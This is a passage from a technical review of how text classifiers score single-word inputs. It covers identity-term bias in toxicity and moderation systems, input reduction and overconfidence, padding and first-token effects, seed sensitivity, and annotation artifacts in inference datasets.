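| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The sums exceed 50, which is more than a single model could reach with about 50 terms, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from balancing the terms. Performance on ordinary comments barely dropped, but most of the bias remained.

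### How much depends on the sentence

A template is a kind of neutral input and, like a filler image, contributes to the score. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) gives Perspective's scores for 27 templates filled with "person". "The person is there" scores 0.05 and "You are a person" 0.11, while "I hate person" scores 0.76 and "Person sucks" 0.89. Scores cannot exceed 1, so replacing "person" with an identity word could raise the last score by at most 0.11, however strongly the classifier associates that word with abuse. Comparing logits would avoid this limit.

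Developers may also fix the bias only for the sentences they test. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective to reduce the bias Dixon and colleagues found. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues tested it again with five new templates, including "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?" (*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, 2021). These sentences only mention the word, so they come close to testing it alone. The researchers tried 2,671 words from the transcripts of three American news programmes, rather than starting from a list of identity terms.

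They judged 65 of the words offensive, and these averaged 0.48 across the templates, compared with 0.11 for the rest. But 50 of the inoffensive words scored at least 0.5 in one or more templates. Seventeen of these concern identity, including "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "feminism" and "women", and most of the others concern violence or sex. The 50 also include "brain" and the name "Dick". Another 325 inoffensive words scored lower but still clearly above a reference group of common words. They include "Black", "she", "your" and "toddler", which few people would have suspected.

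### The same words in real comments

People do write the sentence "I am gay", so a high toxicity score for it is an error. But the score for the word "gay" alone doesn't measure how often a classifier makes such errors in use, because that also depends on the comments it receives. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of the short harmless comments that mention the word and 5% of the long ones. It will flag 33% of these comments on a site where 80% of them are short, but 8.5% on a site where 10% are short.

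*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of Perspective, the later of which used the balancing method, on the templates and on real comments. People rated 1.8 million real comments for toxicity and marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Of the real comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

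The next table is based on their results for the templates. The middle columns show how often a harmless sentence containing the word scored below a toxic sentence about other groups, so 100% is ideal. The last two columns show how often a harmless sentence containing the word scored above a harmless sentence about other groups, so 50% is ideal.

| Word | Below toxic sentences, first version | Below toxic sentences, later version | Above other harmless sentences, first version | Above other harmless sentences, later version |
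|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| black | 99% | 100% | 76% | 82% |
| straight | 100% | 100% | 24% | 33% |

After retraining, the classifier was much better at distinguishing harmless sentences containing "gay" from toxic ones, but it still scored those harmless sentences above nearly all other harmless sentences. A ranking of words would probably have looked much the same before and after retraining.

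Borkan and colleagues found that the groups with the worst results on templates also tended to have the worst results in real comments, but the real comments revealed more bias overall. Comments mentioning Black people were among those most skewed towards toxicity. The templates had largely missed this problem, because harmless template sentences containing "black" almost always scored below toxic ones. The word did raise the scores of template sentences, but these are either clearly harmless or clearly toxic, so a small shift is not enough to confuse the two. Many real comments are closer to the line between harmless and toxic. The retraining also helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, which were the main target of the added data.

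Text length also mattered when Hede and colleagues compared their word scores with people's judgements of the news programmes. Among passages of about 200 words that people considered civil or borderline, only one scored above 0.5, even though words such as "killed" and "Muslim" had exceeded that score in the templates. Perspective made more errors on single speaking turns. On PBS NewsHour, it marked an average of 1.4 turns per episode as toxic, while a human reader marked 0.3 as uncivil.

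Small increases also matter if a researcher averages the scores. People rated the MSNBC programme less civil than the PBS one, but Perspective gave the PBS passages slightly higher toxicity scores on average. Hede and colleagues attribute this partly to the trigger words, which occurred in more PBS segments, and partly to sarcasm on MSNBC that Perspective did not detect. They did not delete the trigger words and score the passages again, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

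The harm also depends on what a website does with the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, the same bias could get comments about being gay published sooner.

### Current moderation systems

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial services still had these associations in 2024. The study tested systems from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw by replacing words for marginalised groups with words for dominant groups, both in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in real social media posts, and measuring the change in the score. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service and in both kinds of text. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average,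 compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Words for Latino people often lowered it. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

Swapping words in real posts changes only one thing and keeps the context realistic, so it combines the main advantages of templates and sampled text. However, the posts came from a collection with a lot of abuse. Of the posts with a neutral word for a marginalised group, 85% had been labelled as hate speech.

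The results of the swaps did not always match the error rates on unaltered text. Google's service wrongly flagged so many texts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected the word "Muslim" to have a large effect, but it did not. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors, which a test of only a few identity words would have missed.

They also read a sample of 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged and used SHAP values to see which words had contributed. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term pointed to hate made up 6% of the cases for Perspective and 27% for Microsoft, with the other services in between. A one-word probe is best suited to finding this error. Many of the remaining cases involved slurs, people arguing against hate, or factual descriptions of discrimination, where more than one word matters.

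Relying on identity words also makes classifiers miss hate speech. On a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A list of high-scoring words doesn't reveal this problem, because the hateful texts often contain none of those words.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems, including general-purpose language models, on over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that they agreed more about sexual orientation, race and gender than about education, class and personal interests. Each sentence contained a hateful phrase, so the study provides little evidence about harmless mentions of these groups.

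Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at texts that moderation should allow. They divided each group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio of 2 means that a system wrongly flags the group's texts twice as often as average. That could mean 40% instead of 20%, or 1% instead of 0.5%, so readers also need the rates themselves. Across five moderation services, the ratio was generally above 1 for seven of nine groups, all except straight people and Christians. The services made fewer of these errors on the longer, creative texts typical of generative AI than on short posts.

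In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails on sentences from the web. Guardrails are models that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The table shows how often each guardrail flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
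| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The direction matches the older findings. The researchers calculated these percentages on sentences that at least one of four simpler filters had already flagged, so they are not error rates for ordinary text. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, the guardrails flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%.

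Two students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to remove a sentence from a collection of text, not whether a chatbot should produce it.

The identity words may not be the cause of the differences either. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of them, so nearly all of these sentences probably contained sexual language. The same list flagged 76.8% of the transgender sentences and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Stranisci and colleagues did not test the same sentences with only the identity words swapped, which would have shown how much of the difference came from those words.

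## Models that stay confident when a text is cut to one word

Classifiers learn from whole texts, but they produce a probability for any input, including a single word that tells a reader almost nothing. Feng and colleagues used the removal effect to shorten texts as far as they could without changing a model's answer. Often only one or two words remained, and the model was usually about as confident as it had been on the full text.

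### Input reduction

Their procedure, input reduction, has four steps.

1. Run the model on the full text and record its answer.
2. For each word, calculate how much the probability of that answer falls when the word is missing.
3. Delete the word with the smallest fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer changes, then go back to the last version that kept it.

Step 2 would normally require running the model once per word. Feng and colleagues instead used the gradient, which estimates the effect of every word in a single pass. They report that it selected the same words as the slower calculation.

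Always deleting the least important word can miss shorter solutions, so the method uses a beam search. It tries deleting each of the five least important words and follows several shortened versions at once. When fewer than eight words remain, it tries fewer than five.

They tested three tasks. Each has two inputs, and they shortened only one of them.

- In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They shortened the question.
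- In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened the second sentence.
- In VQA, the model answers a question about a photograph. They shortened the question.

The average length after reduction was 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. In one SQuAD example, the passage describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's investment on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

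An SNLI example comes closer to showing how a one-word score can mislead. The first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly labelled this a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.977. When the second sentence was reduced to "dancing", the model still chose contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, although the first sentence mentions dancing.

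For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the shortened versions.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

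People did much worse on the shortened versions of SQuAD and VQA, while the model's answers were the same by construction. The SNLI results are less clear, because people averaged 47% across the three labels on the shortened versions, well above the 33% expected from guessing. In a second test, people chose between the shortened text and one with words deleted at random. Their choices split almost evenly on most tasks, so the surviving words did not look especially relevant to them.

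### How much of the confidence comes from the word?

The model still had the passage, the first sentence or the photograph, so these were not truly one-word inputs, and the other input may have been enough to produce the answer. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the reduction with newer models and found that the most common shortened SQuAD question was an empty one. This happened in 40% of cases, where the passage alone led to the same answer.

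A confidence of 0.91 for "did" is hard to interpret without the confidence for an empty question. If that was 0.90, "did" contributed almost nothing. Raw probabilities from a one-word probe are similarly hard to interpret without a class baseline.

The search also favours high confidence, because at each step it deletes the word whose absence leaves the model most confident. Rising confidence is therefore partly a result of selection. The outputs are real, but this selection means that "did" is not a typical one-word question. Ranking words involves a similar selection. If a researcher tests 1,000 words and prints the ten with the highest scores, words with accidentally high scores are the most likely to appear.

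Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model takes only one text as input, but give no figures. A single word can be good evidence of sentiment, so a review cut to "awful" would be less surprising than a question cut to "did".

### Why the models stay confident

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training pushes the probability a model gives the correct label toward one. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the usual penalty, −log p, from 0.105 to 0.010. No training example rewards low confidence on a fragment, so the model isn't trained to lower its confidence when the input makes no sense.

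The softmax makes this worse because a large enough difference between logits always produces near-certainty. With two categories, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring category a probability of 88%, 4 gives 98% and 8 gives 99.97%. An input that produces a large difference will get a high probability even if the model learned from nothing similar. A high score in a one-word ranking may therefore be an extrapolation from longer texts.

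*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) describes another possible cause. Very different inputs can produce similar numbers in the network's last layer, in which case the final step cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. The paper also notes that the highest probability is sometimes exactly 1.0. Words that all score 1.0 would tie in a ranking by probability, although their logits might still differ.

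Ordinary corrections for overconfidence do not solve the problem. One common method divides all logits by a single constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary texts. Feng and colleagues point out that this adjusts confidence overall, not specifically on the fragments. They also ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped.

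### Evidence that the fragments carry real information

Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence is the main explanation. They tested BERT and XLNet, two transformers trained on large amounts of general text before they were trained on questions. Neither model needed longer or more sensible fragments to stay confident, even though earlier research had found such models better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet, and BERT was more confident about the shortened question in 85% of cases.

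Fragments that different models produced from the same question also overlapped far more than randomly shortened questions did. Longpre and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens, with an adjustment for repeats, so two fragments of two words each that share one word overlap by one third. Models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, had an average overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions.

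Fragments also worked for models trained on other datasets, though less well than full questions. They closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Feng and colleagues had found a similar result in a smaller test, where a model with a different design chose the same label for 81.3% of 150 shortened SNLI examples.

This is good evidence that some short inputs contain cues that several models learn. It does not show that the cues are good reasons for the answer, since models trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut. SNLI, for example, contains known shortcut words. But Longpre and colleagues used datasets with different sources and annotator instructions, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

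The result is mildly encouraging for one-word rankings, because a strange word near the top may be a cue that the model also uses in longer texts. But with an overlap of 57%, models trained on the same data can still disagree considerably.

### Training a model to be uncertain

Feng and colleagues tried to repair their models with further training on two kinds of input. On full texts, the models still had to predict the correct label. On texts that input reduction had shortened, they had to spread their probability evenly. The training maximised

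Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

where x is a full text with the correct label y, x̃ is a shortened text, and λ sets the weight of the second part. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two categories, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50% but only 0.33 for 90% and 10%.

| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
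| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on full texts hardly changed, but the models now needed more words to give the same answers. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a model confidence of 0.52. People's accuracy on the shortened questions rose from 31.72% to 51.61% for SQuAD and from 40.60% to 51.85% for VQA. For SNLI, it rose by three to five points on two labels and fell by two on the third. Training on randomly shortened texts did not bring these benefits, so the choice of fragments mattered.

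The repair changed how the SNLI model behaved on fragments, although its accuracy differed by only 0.01 points. Accuracy on ordinary text therefore does not determine what a model does with very short text. In principle, someone could copy a classifier and change only its outputs for one-word texts. If the test set contained no such texts, the copy would have the same accuracy, but its word ranking could be in any order.

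In real networks, behavior on short texts is less independent of behavior on long ones, because the same weights process both. The repair also does not prove that word rankings change. Halving every logit, for example, would make the models less confident but leave the ranking of words by logit the same. Feng and colleagues did not compare word rankings before and after the repair.

Longpre and colleagues found that a simplified version of the repair, tested across six training datasets, lowered F1 by an average of 0.2 points on test data from the same source and 2.7 points on data from other sources. The effect varied widely between datasets. Two models that score equally well on one test set may therefore perform differently on another, and some of what the repair suppressed may have been useful.

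### Are outputs on odd inputs facts about the model?

One reply to these worries is that a model's output for "did" is a fact about that model, however strange the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If removing words lowers a trained model's confidence, the removal caused the drop. It makes no sense to ask what the same model would have done if it had seen such inputs in training, because training on them would have produced a different model.

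People expect an explanation to describe how the model learned to treat words as evidence. One objection to one-word inputs is that they are out-of-distribution, so the model's output also depends on the random seed and the designer's settings, with no data to override these influences.

One example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. One-word texts are normal for this model. But if a researcher measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, every score depends on the model's output for the mask alone, an input that never appeared in the classifier's training data. In a one-word probe, the class baseline has the same weakness if the training data contained no empty texts.

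The reply to Hase and colleagues' objection is strongest when the classifier receives very short texts in normal use. A moderation system, for example, has to score the one-word comment "gay", and the score determines what happens to the comment. For a classifier that only handles long reviews, the score for "good" alone matters only as a guide to how the word affects those reviews, so the objection applies in full.

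### Training on texts with words removed

Hase and colleagues propose training models on shortened texts as well as full ones. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also changed how easily a search could find fragments that preserve confidence. On SNLI, ordinary BERT models were on average 1.65 points more confident on the best fragments Hase and colleagues found than on the full texts, while the retrained models were 14.16 points less confident. Most other datasets showed no large change.

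Training a model on texts cut to one word gives its one-word scores a clearer meaning. Suppose 100 training texts are cut to "good", and 70 of them are labelled positive. The model minimises its penalty by giving "good" a 70% probability of positive, so the score estimates how often texts containing the word are positive. A researcher could get much the same number by counting. The scores also describe the retrained model, so they explain a classifier already in use only if its developer trained it this way.

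The method used to remove words also affects a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on ordinary models, using accuracy to judge how disruptive each was. The two best methods were blocking the model's attention to the removed words and replacing them with a mask token. With the transformer RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. With BERT on the same reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Retraining removed almost all of these differences.

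A one-word probe normally deletes everything except the word. Another option is to keep a text of ordinary length and mask all the other positions. Comparing the word rankings from the two methods would show how much the ranking depends on this choice.

### Length as a clue to the category

The length of a text can also affect its score. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which one category's examples were short and the other's were long. Models learned to associate length with category, whether the examples were training data or part of a prompt. As with toxicity classifiers, such a bias could affect the score of every one-word text.

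Detectors of AI-written text make more mistakes on short inputs. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), human texts that the detector wrongly called AI-written averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it identified correctly. The most common length among these errors was 34 words. The detector seemed to favour the AI category when the text was short. Testing such a detector on single words might therefore make every word look like a sign of AI.

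Some software adds a token that affects short texts more than long ones. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that fastText, a classifier that averages word vectors, automatically adds an end-of-sentence token and learns a weight for it. If the token's score is −4 and a word's is +2, the one-word text scores (2 − 4)/2 = −1. In a text of 99 words, the same token contributes −4/100 = −0.04. The token can change the sign of single words' scores, but it doesn't change their order by logit. The researchers avoided the problem by setting the token's weight to zero.

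### Padding

Software usually processes several texts at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until all have the same length. Hu and Flaxman's emotion classifier used this method with texts of up to 50 words. If they padded every post to the maximum, each one-word post contained 49 padding tokens. Their training data included short posts, so the classifier was trained on some padded text, but posts that were almost all padding were probably much rarer.

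Modern transformers are supposed to ignore padding. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) tested this on 180 classifiers trained on five datasets, excluding those that did little better than guessing. Changing the padded length altered about one in five labels from classifiers based on GPT-2 and none from those based on BERT.

The GPT-2 classifiers had padding on the left, which moved the real words to different positions. For a text of L tokens padded to a length of T, the positions are

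T − L, …, T − 1

A one-token text has position 0 without padding and position 49 when left-padded to 50 tokens. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the word's vector at each position, so the two runs have different inputs. For a classifier trained with a fixed padded length, the unpadded input may be the more unusual one. Numbering the positions from the first real token solved the problem, provided the developers also did this in training. Left padding alone did not cause the problem, since a left-padded Qwen3 model that represents positions by the distance between tokens changed no labels.

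Rounding can also affect the scores. Changing the number of texts processed together moved probabilities by less than 0.00001 at full numerical precision, but it moved one prediction by 56.7 percentage points at a common lower precision. A researcher who probes thousands of words in large batches should therefore use full precision or check how much the scores vary. If no score varies by more than ε, two words whose scores differ by more than 2ε will keep their order.

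Programming errors can also leave padding visible to the model. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately made ten language models treat padding as real text. Four or more padding tokens made the answers of several older or smaller models severely worse, while the Gemma models were robust. One-word texts are the most exposed to this error because they need the most padding.

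### The first position in a transformer

In most large language models, each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, therefore never updates the first token with information from other tokens.

Later tokens give the first token a great deal of attention, whatever it means, and such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel.

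The model also processes this token differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that an early layer adds enormous values to a few of the numbers that represent it. These values remain until the last layers cancel them. Until then, they dominate the result whenever the model rescales the token's numbers before using them, and that result is almost constant. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no special token at the start of a text. In the model's middle layers, the first token's representation was nearly the same for inputs from quite different tasks.

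If a text's only token is in this position, the middle layers receive almost the same input for every word. The differences between words may survive in the other values and reappear when the last layers cancel the large ones. But the model may have processed the word's meaning much less than it would have if the word came later in a sentence. This is an inference, because these studies did not use classifiers to rank words.

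The unusual first position could also distort comparisons between words. Classifiers built on these models usually compute their logits from the last token, which is in the first position for a one-token word but in the more ordinary second position for a word split into two tokens. A ranking might then partly reflect how many tokens each word is split into.

Many models avoid this by adding a start token to every text, which puts the word second. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the start token's representation in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B was identical across eight prompts and about fourteen times as large as those of later tokens. The start token is part of the neutral input, so leaving it out changes the probe. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), removing it from a model that always had it in training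 also removes the attention sink. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that all the Gemma models tested predicted text less well without the start token.

Repeating the word to make the text longer does not reliably solve the problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 2 treats repeated tokens much like a first token, with the same unusually large values. Putting the word in a short neutral sentence would avoid this, but the added words would also affect the result. BERT is less affected because it puts special tokens before and after every text, so the word is never first.

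### Different training runs, different explanations

Two classifiers with the same design and training data can still differ because of the random seed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, the study with the name "John", measured how the seed affects explanations. Its researchers trained 200 models for each task, changing only the seed, and kept those with equivalent accuracy. They then compared the models' importance scores for the words in the same text.

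When "John" marked one category and "James" the other, the scores were almost identical across models. When the second category had no marker word, the average correlation between one model's scores and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7 for texts in that category. Scores were also less stable for telling news from opinion than for telling astrophysics from mathematics, which have more distinctive vocabularies. One-word rankings may follow the same pattern, with the top words stable for categories that have obvious marker words and more arbitrary for the rest.

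The problem also occurs in speech. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that separately trained speech classifiers agreed on most labels but generally not on which parts of the input mattered. Differences in model design can affect which features matter more than the random seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. Models of the same type largely agreed on which features were important, while models of different types, such as linear models and decision trees, often did not.

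Runs can agree on a poor explanation. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that explanation methods can favour certain words or positions, and that this bias is partly reproducible across seeds. A one-word probe could have the same weakness, because every run uses the same neutral input and the same unusual text length.

None of these studies repeated a one-word ranking across seeds, but it would be straightforward to train ten classifiers with different seeds, rank the same vocabulary with each, and report the range of ranks for every word. Averaging the ten rankings would make the order steadier, but the average would describe the training method rather than any one classifier. Anyone checking a classifier already in use would still need that classifier's own scores.

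## Tests where the influential words are known

One way to check a word-ranking method is to test it on a model whose influential words are already known. Some datasets contain words that give away the label, and researchers can also plant such words in the training data. If the model uses these words, an accurate ranking should put them near the top.

### Giveaway words in inference data

SNLI, the dataset on which Feng and colleagues reduced sentences to a word or two, tests natural language inference. Each example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral (neither). Paid online workers each read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

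The hypothesis alone should not reveal the label, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText on the hypotheses without their premises. They also ran the test on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts.

| Test set | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Always choosing the commonest label |
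|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers added 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the list.

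| Label | Some of the top words in SNLI | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Workers replaced "dog" or "guitar" with a more general word, and exact numbers with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Workers added plausible details that the premise does not settle |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Workers negated the premise, or chose something incompatible with it |

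The instructions may have suggested some of these words. Their sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

Entailed hypotheses were also shorter. About half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer were entailments, so a classifier that learned this pattern might favour entailment for any one-word hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. These models were right on 92–93% of the SNLI examples that fastText had classified correctly without the premise, but on only 69–73% of the rest. This suggests that the models relied on the same giveaways, although the first group may also have been easier for other reasons.

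Removing easy examples from a dataset can create new clues to the label. If a researcher discards every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailments and neutral examples, so it becomes evidence against contradiction. Hu and Flaxman probably reversed the meaning of "angry" in the same way when they deleted tag words from Tumblr posts.

### Is every correlated word an artifact?

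In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that "cat" as a sign of contradiction and "amazing" as a sign of a positive film review are both artifacts, although the second seems legitimate. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore argue that, in a dataset meant to test language understanding, every label should be equally likely given any single word. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately can benefit from using "amazing".

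They represent biased data collection as a person who rejects some of the available texts. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the person discards the negative ones with probability r. For each positive text that remains, there are on average 1 − r negative ones, so

P(positive, given "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, 67% of the remaining texts are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this percentage, but it does make the bias easier to detect. To test for it, Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

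z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the proportion of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the proportion expected without bias (one third in SNLI), and n is the number of occurrences. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, z is 2.4 for a word that occurs 300 times and 24 for one that occurs 30,000 times. The researchers tested 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold, which works out at about 5. Only the more frequent word would exceed it, although unsmoothed PMI would rank the two equally. The strongest words for neutral on this test are "for" and "to".

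Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" would also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas hardly anyone uses "amazing" to express disapproval.

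A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Here is a simple case of Eisenstein's argument, with four equally common sentences.

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | positive |
| The pizza wasn't great | negative |
| The pizza was awful | negative |
| The pizza wasn't awful | positive |

Each word occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, so none of them counts as an artifact. But replacing "great" with "awful", or "was" with "wasn't", always reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein shows that such a perfect balance would be extremely rare in real data, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Deciding which correlations are harmful therefore requires knowledge of the task, for example that an actor's name should not affect a review's sentiment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also separates features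 that the label depends on from those it does not, and argues that the first kind is more common in language tasks.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for interpreting a one-word ranking. If a classifier were trained on the pizza reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" might appear in its positive list, and their scores would not show which one is a problem.

### Does the model use the word?

PMI and z describe correlations in the training data, but a model may not use all of them. Gardner and colleagues checked this with a one-word probe. They put a single word in the premise and left the hypothesis empty, then did the reverse, and averaged the probability the model gave the label over the two runs. For each label, they compared 50 words with high z values with 50 words with low ones.

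On SNLI, the classifier gave the high-z words 14.7 percentage points more probability of entailment, 12.5 points more of contradiction and 7.9 points more of neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The class baseline is the same for both groups of words, so it cannot explain these differences.

This is good evidence that one-word scores reflect correlations the model has learned. But the researchers compared averages of 50 words, so the result does not show whether "nobody" or "sleeping" would top a full ranking. They also warn that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the words in context. They used these inputs because swapping high-z and low-z words in real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense.

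Changing real sentences is a more direct test when a sensible replacement exists. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of change.

- An invariance test changes something that should be irrelevant, such as an actor's name in a review. If the prediction changes, the model uses the name.
- A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that reverses the correct label, such as replacing "great" with "awful". If the prediction stays the same, the model has missed something important.

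A researcher can also insert a word into many real sentences and average the change in the score. This measures the same kind of difference as the inclusion effect, but from real sentences instead of an empty text. Swapping one word for another has the further advantage of keeping the text about the same length.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such tests. One language model suggests patterns that might give away the label, and a statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with the label. Another language model then rewrites real examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for that label falls. The table shows four of the ten patterns they found in MultiNLI. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

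| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal, in points | Models found to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
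| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

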